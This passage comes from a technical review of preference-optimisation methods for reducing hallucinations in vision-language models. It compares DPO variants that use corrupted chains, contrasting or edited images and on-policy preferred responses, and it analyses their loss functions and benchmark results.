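The loss compares the preferred chain with each rejected chain, using the original image and question. Another term compares full responses, each consisting of a chain and its answer. Fang and colleagues built the data from 20,000 examples in RLAIF-V and report fewer hallucinations across the five reasoning models they trained. Before the preference stage, they also fine-tune each model on its own chains with the least informative 10 percent of tokens removed. This step alone reduces hallucinations, so provoked errors cannot account for all of the full method's gains.

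Unlike masking the image, the misleading prompt instructs the model to ignore the picture, so the details it invents may not be the ones it would otherwise produce by mistake. Including the original chain among the rejected responses ensures that at least some of the errors are ordinary.

Kong and colleagues' method, RC-DPO, corrupts the chain itself. They measure how much attention each token in a chain pays to the image and delete the top 20 percent. For the preferred chain, they search through many possible reasoning steps and let a verifier score the results. In addition to ordinary DPO, they use a term that keeps the answer $a_w$ fixed and changes only the chain before it:

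$$M=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,m,c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x,m,c_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x,m,c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x,m,c_l)}$$

Here $c_w$ is the good chain and $c_l$ the corrupted one. The margin grows when the answer becomes more probable after the good chain than after the corrupted one. Training used 5,000 examples for this stage, after fine-tuning on 10,000 to teach the models a regular format. The response-level CHAIR scores on 300 COCO images were:

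| Model | Original | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision-7B | 36.7 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 34.0 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 30.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | 31.7 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

In the ablations, scores got worse without the deletions and without the search for good chains, and worst without the additional loss term. This supports training on the chain, but gives weaker support for deleting words to imitate errors. For example, deleting the three most visual words, a fifth of the total, turns the chain "The table holds a plate of broccoli and carrots, and a spoon lies beside it" into "The table holds a plate of and, and a lies beside it." No VLM would normally write this. The model can learn to give the answer a lower probability after such a chain from the broken grammar alone, without using the image.

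### Whether provoked errors resemble ordinary ones

The most direct test would be to measure how often the untampered model makes each provoked error when given the clear image, but the published checks are less direct.

Lu and colleagues compared APASI's design with LLaVA-1.5-7B's ordinary hallucinations. Of the objects the model hallucinated, 67.9 percent were among the five that most often appear with an object it had named correctly. Position also mattered, since removing the fifth sentence from each description lowered the response-level CHAIR score from 51.0 to 37.0, whereas removing the first lowered it only to 49.8. APASI's errors therefore match ordinary ones in their typical subject and position. This doesn't show that the model would write the same invented sentences when it can see the image.

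They also calculated the log probabilities of preferred and rejected responses for 1,000 examples. As APASI replaced fewer sentences, the rejected responses became more probable and harder to distinguish from the preferred ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because the two responses then share more text. The probability of the invented sentence alone, given the clear image, would be more informative.

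Zhang and colleagues checked whether their pairs had the right order. Qwen3-Max, a language model, compared both responses with a good and a bad human answer to the same question. It flagged 510 of the 5,733 original pairs because the preferred response was poor or scored below the rejected one. Their automatic filter, which used only the model's probabilities, removed 287 pairs, including 236 of those flagged. That left 274 flagged pairs, about 5 percent of the training data. A pair can pass the check even if its rejected response is as good as the preferred one. The check also tests only whether erasing or blurring made the answer worse, not whether the resulting mistake is typical.

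The random-masking control in *HII-DPO* provides better evidence on whether the model's habits matter. The paper includes a benchmark of about 800 masked images on which several VLMs all mentioned the hidden object. LLaVA-1.5-7B did so in 68.6 percent of its descriptions before training, 37.2 percent after training on randomly masked objects, and 18.8 percent after training on masked objects it had continued to mention. Targeting the model's habit instead of masking objects at random thus halved the errors on masked images. On AMBER's ordinary photographs, the same change lowered the hallucination rate only from 15.8 to 13.5 percent, so most of the extra benefit did not carry over.

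Before training, a trainer could measure how probable each provoked error is when the unmodified model is given the clear image. The trainer could then replace very improbable errors with ones that the model is more likely to repeat.

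## The case for changing the image instead of the answer

Suppose the preferred response mentions a spoon and the rejected one a fork in most of a trainer's pairs. The VLM can widen the margin on these pairs by writing "spoon" more often whenever it describes a table, whatever the photograph shows, and it will then call a real fork a spoon. A better rejected response makes this shortcut less rewarding but does not remove it, because both responses in a pair go with the same image. Some researchers therefore add pairs in which the preferred response stays the same and the rejected item is an image.

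Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, separate the influence of the text from that of the image by splitting the log probability of a response:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x,m)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+g(y,m)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the response when the model receives no image, and $g$ is the change that the image makes. An ordinary text pair trains on the difference

$$\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]+\big[g(y_w,m)-g(y_l,m)\big]$$

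and the margin grows if either bracket does. An image pair has the same response on both sides, so the text-only part cancels:

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x,m)-\log\pi(y_w\mid x,m')=g(y_w,m)-g(y_w,m')$$

DPO also subtracts the reference model's values, but these stay constant during training.

Image pairs also allow a shortcut. If every rejected image is blurred, the model can learn to make all responses less likely given a blurred image, without learning anything about spoons. Much of the work since 2024 has therefore gone into choosing the rejected image.

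### Rejecting a crop of the photograph

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) started by training Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 text pairs from Silkie, a collection of responses by 12 VLMs. They did this once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images may have been slightly better. The result is striking, but DPO with the images had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so removing the images could not have lowered the score much.

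Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the ordinary loss. With $\rho(y,m)$ again standing for the log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, the full loss for one example is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w,m)-\beta\rho(y_l,m)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w,m)-\beta\rho(y_w,m')\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w,m)-\delta\big)$$

The middle term compares the image pair. The last term is an anchor against likelihood displacement and depends only on the preferred response. With $\delta=0$, the default, it pushes hardest when that response has lost probability since the start of training. Wang and colleagues also tried anchors that limit the probability of the rejected response and of the preferred response given the rejected image, but these had no clear benefit.

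Bunny's results show how much each part contributed and how much depended on the rejected image:

| Training | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) | Object HalBench, response level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 53 | 40.3 |
| With image pairs: random image | 46 | 40.7 |
| With image pairs: standard distortions (MoCo v2) | 44 | 32.3 |
| With image pairs: crop, 20–50% | 42 | 33.7 |
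| With image pairs: crop, 0–20% | 42 | 27.0 |

On Object HalBench, pairing the original with a random image worked no better than using no image pairs. A model can tell a kitchen from a street without detecting the cutlery, so such a pair teaches it little. Wang and colleagues say the crops worked because they were partly erased but still similar to the original. They don't make clear whether the crop percentage is the part kept or removed. Their remark that the crops contain "insufficient visual information" suggests the part kept, in which case the best rejected image was a small fragment of the photograph.

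The reduction in hallucinations sometimes came with lower coverage. Bunny's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 64.9 to 37.7 percent, but its coverage also fell, from 75.6 to 67.4 percent. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate fell from 34.7 to 24.5 percent, and its coverage rose slightly. Ordinary DPO on the same data left LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate at 34.5 percent.

Bunny also improved most on questions that can't be answered correctly from habit. On MMHal-Bench's questions with a false premise, its score rose from 0.83 to 4.17 out of 6, compared with 1.50 after ordinary DPO. On questions about attributes, its score fell from 3.92 to 3.08. Each question type has only about a dozen questions, so these scores are rough.

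Image pairs have since become a common addition: OPA-DPO includes an image term, and OViP generates images to go with its sampled responses.

### The normalising term

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the image term in mDPO is not a proper DPO loss, because the normalising term $\beta\log Z(x,m)$ does not cancel when the images differ. For one response and two images, the difference in reward is

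$$r(x,m,y_w)-r(x,m',y_w)=u+c$$

$$u=\beta\rho(y_w,m)-\beta\rho(y_w,m'),\qquad c=\beta\log\frac{Z(x,m)}{Z(x,m')}$$

mDPO trains on $-\log\sigma(u)$ where the derivation calls for $-\log\sigma(u+c)$. Since $c$ does not depend on the policy, the two gradients are

$$-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sigma(-u-c)\,\nabla_\theta u$$

The two gradients point in the same direction for any one pair and differ only in weight. Before the first update, $u$ is zero, so mDPO gives every image pair a weight of 0.5. The full expression would give 0.12 to a pair with $c=2$ and 0.88 to one with $c=-2$. Liu and colleagues argue that without the adjustment for $c$, the model attends too much to some images and too little to others.

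The objection is weaker than it looks, because $Z$ depends on the reward, which text pairs do not fully determine. If we add the same amount to the reward of every response to an image, the preferences between those responses and the best policy stay the same, but $\beta\log Z(x,m)$ changes by that amount. We can therefore choose the reward $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, for which $\log Z$ is zero for every image and mDPO's loss is exact. Leaving out $c$ is an assumption about how to compare rewards across images, and only experiments can show whether it is a poor one.

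Liu and colleagues avoid the assumption. Their method, SymMPO, finds the most similar other image in the data set, $m'$, and obtains a correct answer to the same question about it, $y'_w$. The two answers then serve as rejected responses for each other:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w,m)-\beta\rho(y'_w,m)\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y'_w,m')-\beta\rho(y_w,m')\big)$$

Each half of the loss compares two responses to one image, so the normalising terms cancel. Using both halves also removes the text-only shortcut, because if the model comes to prefer the spoon sentence to the fork sentence regardless of the image, the margin in the first half grows and the margin in the second shrinks by the same amount. SymMPO adds anchors for both answers, a small penalty on the squared difference between the two margins, and the ordinary DPO loss on separate text pairs.

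*Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) also uses two matched images and two answers, but groups them by answer. The spoon sentence should be more likely for the spoon photograph than for the fork photograph, and the reverse for the fork sentence. The two margins have the same sum as those in SymMPO, but different terms cancel within each margin because of the grouping.

In-context visual contrastive optimisation (IC-VCO), the method in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, gives the model both images at once, in random order, and instructs it to respond based on one of them, such as the first. Both responses then have the same input, so the terms cancel again. The model will normally receive one image, so IC-VCO also trains on single images. When the two-image comparison is correct and more confident than the single-image one, an extra term pulls the single-image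 preference towards it.

The paper tests the effect of the mismatch by replacing text pairs with image pairs in the single-image setting. The average score over five benchmarks was 1.97 points lower with one set of contrasting images and 0.56 lower with another. However, this swap changes what the model learns to compare as well as whether the normalising terms cancel. A more useful comparison in the same paper is between mDPO, which leaves these terms out, and a version of SymMPO without its separate text pairs. With two VLMs and two sets of images, their overall scores never differed by more than 0.2 points, and each method scored higher twice. Leaving out the terms therefore appears to do little harm in practice.

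### Selecting or editing the rejected image

A single rejected image differs from the original in particular ways, and a model may learn only those differences. For the broccoli photograph, an image of a bowl of fruit would teach the model nothing about cutlery. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MISP-DPO, which uses three rejected images per example, chosen to differ from the original in different ways.

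The selection program uses CLIP to convert each image and its question into a combined vector, then subtracts each candidate image's vector from the original's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a small number of active features, processes these differences. Ideally, its features correspond to things like object, colour and layout. A candidate scores highly if its difference activates the features strongly or is hard to rebuild. The program picks images one at a time, with a bonus for images whose features differ from those already picked. For a photograph of a fruit cake, it selected sandwiches, cakes with other decorations, and scenes with a cake in the background.

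The loss uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. Let $M_i$ be the margin between the original image and the $i$-th rejected one, for the same preferred response. The probability that the original ranks above all $N$ rejected images gives the loss

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

This is the usual loss when there is one rejected image. With three rejected images, each starts with a weight of one quarter, and the weight then shifts to the image the model separates least well from the original. The normalising terms also differ between images here, and Li and colleagues leave them out.

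They kept the model and loss the same and changed only the rejected images. All the versions below include text pairs from RLHF-V, and the scores are hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench:

| Rejected images | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, text pairs only | 18.8 | 11.5 |
| Three random images | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Three most similar images | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| One noisy image and two selected | 14.6 | 12.5 |
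| Three selected images | 13.5 | 11.5 |

The evidence slightly favours selecting images carefully over choosing them at random. Selected images did best for the smaller model and tied for best with text pairs alone for the larger one. They beat random images by three answers out of 96 for the smaller model and five for the larger. On HallusionBench, they beat random images by 0.5 to 1.6 points across three models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. Using five images instead of three lowered the HallusionBench score.

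Editing the image allows more control than selecting another one. To build IC-VCO's data, a VLM reads the image and both responses and plans one change. If the rejected response contains a specific hallucination, the plan is usually to make it true. For example, if the response mentions a fork that isn't there, an image editor adds one. This accounts for 15,738 of the 19,453 finished examples. In the rest, the edit makes the image contradict some detail of the correct response. The VLM then rewrites a few words of the correct response to match the new image.

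The pipeline pads each photograph to the size the editor needs and crops it back afterwards, so everything outside the edit stays in place. The average CLIP similarity between original and edited images was 94.7 out of 100, compared with 72.9 for images generated from text. A generated image may differ from the original in lighting, background and style, and a model can use any of these to tell the two apart.

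The paper compares the two kinds of contrasting image across six training methods. These are the average scores over five benchmarks:

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated → edited | LLaVA-OneVision, generated → edited |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 → 60.40 | 64.97 → 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 → 62.02 | 65.70 → 66.24 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 → 60.38 | 65.08 → 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 → 61.41 | 66.00 → 66.34 |
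| SymMPO | 61.50 → 62.11 | 65.88 → 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 → 63.35 | 66.26 → 66.82 |

Every method improved with the edited images, which is unusually consistent for this field, but the responses changed too. The new responses differ in a few words, and the single-image losses on the edited examples score only those words. Plain DPO uses no image pairs and still gained 1.11 points on LLaVA-OneVision, so some of the benefit probably comes from the text.

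Which skills improve also depends on the kinds of edits. Only 828 of the edits concern relations between objects. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave scored 70.5 on AMBER's relation questions after IC-VCO training with edited images, compared with 75.6 after training with generated images and 74.5 for the original model.

The anchor contributed more than any other part of IC-VCO. Removing it lowered the overall score for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave from 63.35 to 61.15, while removing the single-image training lowered it only to 62.69. When an image-based method outperforms plain DPO, some of the gain may therefore come from the anchor rather than the images. In mDPO's experiments with Bunny, however, the image pairs contributed more than the anchor.

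### Insensitivity across images and within one

Feng and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can fail to use an image. In across-image insensitivity, the model's preference between two responses barely changes when a different image replaces the original. A model that described the original broccoli photograph and the version with a fork in the same words would show this problem. In within-image insensitivity, the image raises the probability of the right and wrong responses by about the same amount, so $g(y_w,m)-g(y_l,m)$ is close to zero. This would happen if a model detected something metallic beside the plate but could not identify the utensil.

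Suppose a rejected image carries so little information that, compared with no image, it changes the log probability of either response by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that replacing it with the original image changes the preference for the right response over the wrong one by at most $\delta$. The original can then add at most $\delta+2\varepsilon$ to that preference compared with no image. So if a blank image has no effect and replacing it with the original changes nothing, the original has no effect on the preference either.

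PEA-DPO uses image pairs for the across-image problem and text pairs for the within-image problem. The case for using text pairs this way is weaker than Feng and colleagues suggest. They call the method's effect provable because text pairs widen the gap between the two responses, but under their own formula, changes in the text-only part can also widen this gap.

To make a rejected image, the program creates 30 copies of the photograph, masks a random 9 percent of each, and keeps the copy whose CLIP vector is least similar to the original's. The idea is that the mask that changes the vector most has covered something important. However, CLIP does not receive the question. If the question were "What is beside the plate?", the program might mask the broccoli and leave the spoon, and "A spoon" would still be correct for the rejected image.

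The loss also departs from DPO. It drops the reference model and uses $h(y,m)$, the average log probability per token:

$$\max\big(0,\;1.5-h(y_w,m)+h(y_l,m)\big)+0.2\,\max\big(0,\;4.5-h(y_w,m)+h(y_w,m')\big)$$

A pair stops affecting the model once it reaches its target. The target for image pairs is hard to reach. It is an average gap of 4.5, which means the tokens must be about 90 times less probable with the masked image, even though the mask hides less than a tenth of the image. Most image pairs therefore probably keep affecting the model throughout training.

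Training on 13,000 images from RLAIF-V's data reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 53.6 to 4.3 percent. The choice of mask made a moderate difference on AMBER:

| Rejected image | AMBER, hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Mask chosen with CLIP | 10.3 |
| Random crop | 11.3 |
| Entirely black image | 12.3 |
| Rotated image | 12.5 |
| Random blocks masked, 30% of the image | 14.1 |

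A black image worked better than a photograph with random blocks missing. The masked photograph may still support the response, in which case training penalises a correct statement, whereas a black image contains no scene and so never supports it. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that SymMPO worked better with similar, noisy or generated images than with black or cropped ones. SymMPO needs a sensible answer for the second image, and a black image doesn't allow one.

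PEA-DPO has a low hallucination rate, but the 7B model's coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0 to 46.7 percent. On Object HalBench, its responses mentioned 52.3 percent of the objects present, compared with 54.5 percent for DAMA, a rival method with a hallucination rate of 10.3 percent. The PEA-DPO model is somewhat more cautious, but not enough to explain the whole difference in hallucination rates between the two methods.

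### Adding image pairs to text pairs

Most of these methods use image pairs as a supplement. The case for adding them rests on whether they improve a model that already has good text pairs, and the results are mixed. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with three losses on the same 21,400 images and questions:

| Training | Object HalBench, response level (%) | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) | AMBER yes/no questions, F1 |
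|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 56.2 | 74.5 |
| DPO | 12.9 | 49.0 | 82.6 |
| mDPO | 19.9 | 50.0 | 86.3 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 42.7 | 87.7 |

Both methods with contrasting images did better than DPO on yes/no questions and worse on descriptions, and the 13B model showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues blame their data, because they used a VLM's captions to sort true claims from false ones and these captions miss fine details. That doesn't explain why DPO did best on descriptions, since its responses were made from the same captions. DPO's descriptions may have mentioned fewer objects, but the paper reports no coverage scores to check this.

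When Liu and colleagues removed only the two-image comparison from SymMPO, the hallucination rate fell slightly on Object HalBench, from 19.5 to 18.1 percent, but rose on MMHal-Bench from 42.7 to 50.0 percent. Removing the penalty on unequal margins, which has a weight of only 0.0001, raised the MMHal-Bench rate to 54.2 percent. Such a large change from such a small term suggests that differences of several answers on MMHal-Bench can arise by chance.

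Feng and colleagues trained with each kind of pair separately. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 45 percent with one kind, 38 percent with the other and 36 percent with both, but the paper's labels leave it unclear which kind gave which result. The better kind alone came within two answers of the combination. The combination had a clearer advantage on AMBER, with an object-level score of 1.9 against 2.5.

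Some evidence also supports using image pairs on their own. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) compares training on pairs that keep the answer and corrupt the image with training on pairs that keep the image and change the answer. It uses the same process to generate the questions and images for both. The corruptions included blur, pixelation and edits to the content. Training on the image pairs gave higher scores on every metric in the comparison.

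The most recent of these methods grades images by how clearly they show the evidence, instead of dividing them into good and bad. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of each photograph: one that enlarges the region to which the model pays most attention, the original, and one with heavy noise. It trains the model to make the preferred response more likely with the enlarged version than with the original, and more likely with the original than with the noisy version. For LLaVA-NeXT, the full method reduced the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 11.3 to 4.3 percent. Without the image terms the rate was 9.0 percent, so they accounted for most of the reduction in this case.

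Newer models have gained less. Zou and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several losses, and its rate on the same benchmark fell from 40.7 percent to 38.5 with DPO, 39.2 with mDPO and 35.8 with their own method, so adding mDPO's image pairs and anchor to DPO gave no benefit. Li and colleagues tested three models, and all three had a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench with text pairs alone than with mDPO, although mDPO gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a higher average rating. Li and colleagues ran mDPO with its original settings, including a smaller $\beta$ than in their own method.

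Zou and colleagues also tested the trained models on KIE-HVQA, which requires reading degraded text in images. Accuracy fell from 43.5 percent to 29.0 percent with DPO, 27.8 percent with mDPO and 31.6 percent with their method. They suspect that training weakened the model's ability to follow the benchmark's long instructions. DPO, which uses no image pairs, lost almost as much accuracy as mDPO, so most of the drop must come from something the methods share, and rewarding the model for using the image did not prevent it.

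## Which half of the pair must come from the model

The common advice to use on-policy data combines two claims. One is that the rejected response should be a mistake the model makes, because training then lowers the probability of a real error. The other is that the preferred response should be one the model could have written, because otherwise training can't make it likely enough to matter.

Either claim could be true without the other. A trainer can reject the VLM's own fork sentence and still take the preferred response from another of the model's samples, from a corrected version of the fork sentence, or from a person who has never read the model's output. Comparisons between whole methods usually change both responses at once, so they don't test the two claims separately.

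### Learning an improbable answer

Yang and colleagues make the strongest form of the claim about preferred responses. They argue that the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO prevents a policy from ever learning a response to which the reference model gives almost no probability. If the trained policy gives such a response some probability, the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for that response is enormous, and the divergence goes to infinity as the reference probability goes to zero.

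A pair's gradient can nearly vanish while the model is still very unlikely to write the preferred response. Suppose a preferred response of 100 tokens has a log probability of −200, or −2 per token, and $\beta=0.1$. The pair's gradient starts with a weight of 0.5. If training raises the log probability by 40 nats (units of natural logarithm) and leaves that of the rejected response unchanged, the margin is 4 and the weight drops to 0.018. The preferred response is now about $10^{17}$ times more probable, but its log probability is −160, which is a probability below $10^{-69}$, so the model will not write it. A response that starts at −13.4, such as 60 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, needs a gain of only 12 nats to have a one-in-four chance of being written, and the pair's weight is then still 0.23.

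The arithmetic is correct, but the divergence is not infinite. A softmax over finite logits gives every token some probability, so no response has zero probability. If the policy moved half of its probability to the response with a log-probability of −200 and scaled everything else down evenly, the divergence would be about 99 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty would be 9.9 units of reward, which is large but finite. The DPO loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, so it does not prevent the change.

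What the argument does show is that learning would be very slow. Suppose the margin grows at a rate proportional to the pair's weight:

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=k\,\sigma(-M)\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{M+e^{M}-1}{k}$$

The response needs to gain about 199 nats to reach a probability of one half, which corresponds to a margin of about 20. Under this assumption, reaching a margin of 20 takes eight million times as long as reaching 4. Real training doesn't follow the equation exactly, but nobody trains for nearly that long.

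Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive where DPO would end up with unlimited data and training. They study text-only models, but the derivation also applies with an image in the prompt. If preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

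With $\beta=1$ and rejected responses sampled from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$. The model's responses would then have the same distribution as the preferred responses, however improbable those were at the start. The objective therefore allows the model to learn the preferred responses, and the obstacle that Yang and colleagues describe is one of optimisation.

The model also doesn't need to reproduce the whole preferred response. Most of the 200 nats may come from unusual phrasing, while the trainer only cares whether the model says "spoon". Raising the probability of "spoon" from 0.3 to 0.9 increases its log probability by only 1.1 nats, so the total log probability of a response is a poor guide to whether the model can learn the correction in it. Unusual phrasing can still interfere with training, because learning it widens the margin and reduces the pair's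 weight before the model has learned much about the spoon.

### OPA-DPO

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to make the preferred responses more probable before DPO begins. Their method, on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), has four steps:

1. The VLM answers questions about 4,800 images from RLAIF-V's data, sampling at a temperature of 1.
2. GPT-4V checks each answer sentence by sentence against the image and a reference answer, scores it, and rewrites the faulty parts with as few changes as possible.
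3. The VLM trains by imitation on the reference answers and the corrected answers for two epochs. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates small matrices added to the model's weights.
4. DPO starts from the resulting model, which also serves as the reference model.

The reference answers are the preferred responses from RLAIF-V, so they may contain errors. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4V sometimes adds hallucinations.

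Let $y_a$ be the reference answer, $y_c$ the corrected answer, $y_g$ the VLM's original answer and $m'$ the image with 30 percent of its pixels masked at random. With $\rho$ now measured against the model from step 3, and leaving out the sentence weights, the loss for one example is

$$\sum_{y\in\{y_a,y_c\}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y,m)-\beta\rho(y_g,m)\big)-0.2\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y,m)-\beta\rho(y,m')\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y,m)\big)\Big]$$

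The first term compares texts, the second compares images and the third is an anchor, as in mDPO. For corrected answers, sentences that misread the image count three times as much in the image term. Yang and colleagues also weight the text term to focus training on the errors, but their table gives fully accurate sentences the most weight (2.5) and completely wrong ones the least (1.0).

Both extra terms reduce hallucination and repetition. With the full method, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 11.6 percent on AMBER, and 0.6 percent of its descriptions got stuck repeating words or sentences. These figures were 15.4 and 15.7 percent without the image term, and 13.2 and 6.7 percent without the anchors. Raising the weight on the image term from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the hallucination rate to 9.3 percent, but 20.8 percent of the descriptions then got stuck.

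The most important test removes step 3. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AMBER hallucination rate was 11.6 percent with the alignment stage and 22.6 percent without it. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO needs on-policy preferred responses. Their other results include the alignment stage on its own, which makes a fuller comparison possible:

| Model and benchmark | Original (%) | Alignment only (%) | DPO only (%) | Both (%) |
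|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AMBER | 34.7 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 11.6 |
| 7B, Object HalBench | 55.7 | 28.0 | 23.0 | 13.0 |
| 13B, AMBER | 31.8 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 12.8 |
| 13B, Object HalBench | 51.0 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 16.3 |

If alignment let DPO learn from the corrections, DPO should achieve more after alignment than without it. For the 7B model on AMBER, DPO removed 12.1 points without alignment and 11.6 with it, so the effects of the two stages simply added together. On Object HalBench, DPO cut the 7B model's rate by 59 percent without alignment and by 54 percent after it. The 13B model fits the theory better on AMBER, where DPO removed 4.3 points without alignment and 8.6 with it, but on Object HalBench DPO removed 18.3 points without alignment and 15.0 with it.

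The alignment stage clearly helps, but much of the benefit may come from extra supervised training on corrected answers. Imitation doesn't always help, as the RLHF-V experiment with GPT-4V's long descriptions showed. Imitating answers close to the model's own may work better, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

Yang and colleagues found that more data barely improved the model after alignment alone, but the full method kept improving. The full method's AMBER rate for the 7B model fell from 15.1 percent with 2,400 examples to 11.6 percent with 4,800.

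They also measured how far each stage moved the 7B model, using the average KL divergence per token on 200 heavily corrected answers. DPO alone moved it by 0.039 nats, and alignment alone by 0.276, about seven times as far. DPO after alignment added only 0.025. They argue that DPO could not move the model far enough by itself. But the peak learning rate was 20 times higher in the alignment stage, and the published comparison doesn't include DPO with a higher learning rate.

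In their measurements, DPO without alignment barely changed the average log probability of the corrected answers. This confirms that the model hardly learned them, but it doesn't fit the explanation that the answers' own gains in log probability drove the weight towards zero. For a 100-token answer to gain 40 nats, its average log probability would have to rise by 0.4 per token. The margin may have grown because the rejected answers became less probable, or the updates may have been too small to move the corrected answers much.

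Not all published methods need an alignment stage either. Yang and colleagues list HSA-DPO among the methods with off-policy preferred responses, yet its AMBER hallucination rate for LLaVA-1.5-13B is 13.4 percent, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8 percent. OPA-DPO used fewer examples (4,800 rather than 8,000), but HSA-DPO still worked with preferred responses that were improbable under the model.

Questions with a false premise best illustrate when alignment might be necessary. One of Yang and colleagues' examples is a request to describe a girl's outfit in a picture of a basketball. A VLM that always accepts the premise would almost never say there is no girl, so sampling from it is unlikely to produce a suitable preferred response. In their examples, DPO without alignment generally left the absurd answers unchanged and alignment alone sometimes failed too, but models trained with both rejected the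 premise. These are selected examples, so they don't establish how often each approach works.

OPA-DPO also provides indirect evidence that rejected responses don't have to be strictly on-policy. It works well even though the VLM writes the rejected answers in step 1, before the alignment stage changes the model. By the time DPO starts, those answers are no longer samples from the current policy, and the model already makes some of their mistakes less often. The answers may still count as on-policy in Yang and colleagues' looser sense. Sampling new ones after step 3 would show whether using the model's more recent mistakes improves results.

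### Replacing only the preferred response

Yu, Xu and colleagues ran a more direct test of the preferred half. They kept the prompts and the VLM's hallucinated answers but replaced the model's own clean answers with reference answers from the source data. Both versions used the ordinary DPO loss without their reweighting. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Preferred response | Object HalBench, response level (%) | Object HalBench, object level (%) | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) |
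|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own clean answer | 13.67 | 3.45 | 34 |
| Reference answer | 24.33 | 7.20 | 48 |

The response-level difference is about 32 descriptions in 300, too large to dismiss as noise. It is the clearest evidence that the source of the preferred response matters when the rejected response stays the same.

However, the result doesn't support the claim that models can't learn improbable responses. An earlier round of training, with reference answers as the preferred responses, had lowered the model's Object HalBench rate only from 55.00 to 48.67 percent. In the second round, training on reference answers halved the rate to 24.33 percent. The rounds used different learning rates and numbers of epochs, so the weak first result may partly reflect those settings.

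Replacing the preferred response changed its probability, but also introduced a mismatch in style between the two responses, which the model can use to widen the margin. Yu, Xu and colleagues report that the first round made responses much longer, which was one reason they included it. They also report an example in which a second round with reference answers led to repetition. Longer descriptions have more room for hallucinations, and the comparison doesn't control for length.

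Two experiments from earlier sections suggest that style accounts for some of the penalty. In the tests on medical images and in the rewording of SENTINEL's pairs, preferred responses that weren't in the model's own wording worked fairly well once the rejected responses matched them in style.

Yu, Xu and colleagues also give two theoretical reasons for preferring on-policy data. The first is that DPO only reweights the reference model, and a bounded weight can't make a response likely if the reference model gives it almost no probability. But the weight is $\exp(r/\beta)$ up to normalisation, so with $\beta=0.1$, a reward of 20 multiplies the probability by $e^{200}$, enough to cancel a log probability of −200. Ruling this out would require a much tighter bound, which the DPO loss doesn't impose.

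The second reason is their Remark 4.1, whose sign error came up earlier. It concerns the gap between the most probable hallucinated word, $h$, and a correct word, $c$, after the model trains on a third word, $z$. For a small step of size $\eta$, their proof gives

$$(p_h-p_c)_{\text{new}}=(p_h-p_c)-\eta\,\big[g(p_h)-g(p_c)\big],\qquad g(p)=p\Big(p-\sum_j p_j^2+p_z\Big)$$

They correctly show that $g(p_h)\geq g(p_c)$, so the bracket can't be negative and the gap can't grow, which is the reverse of the claim in the remark.

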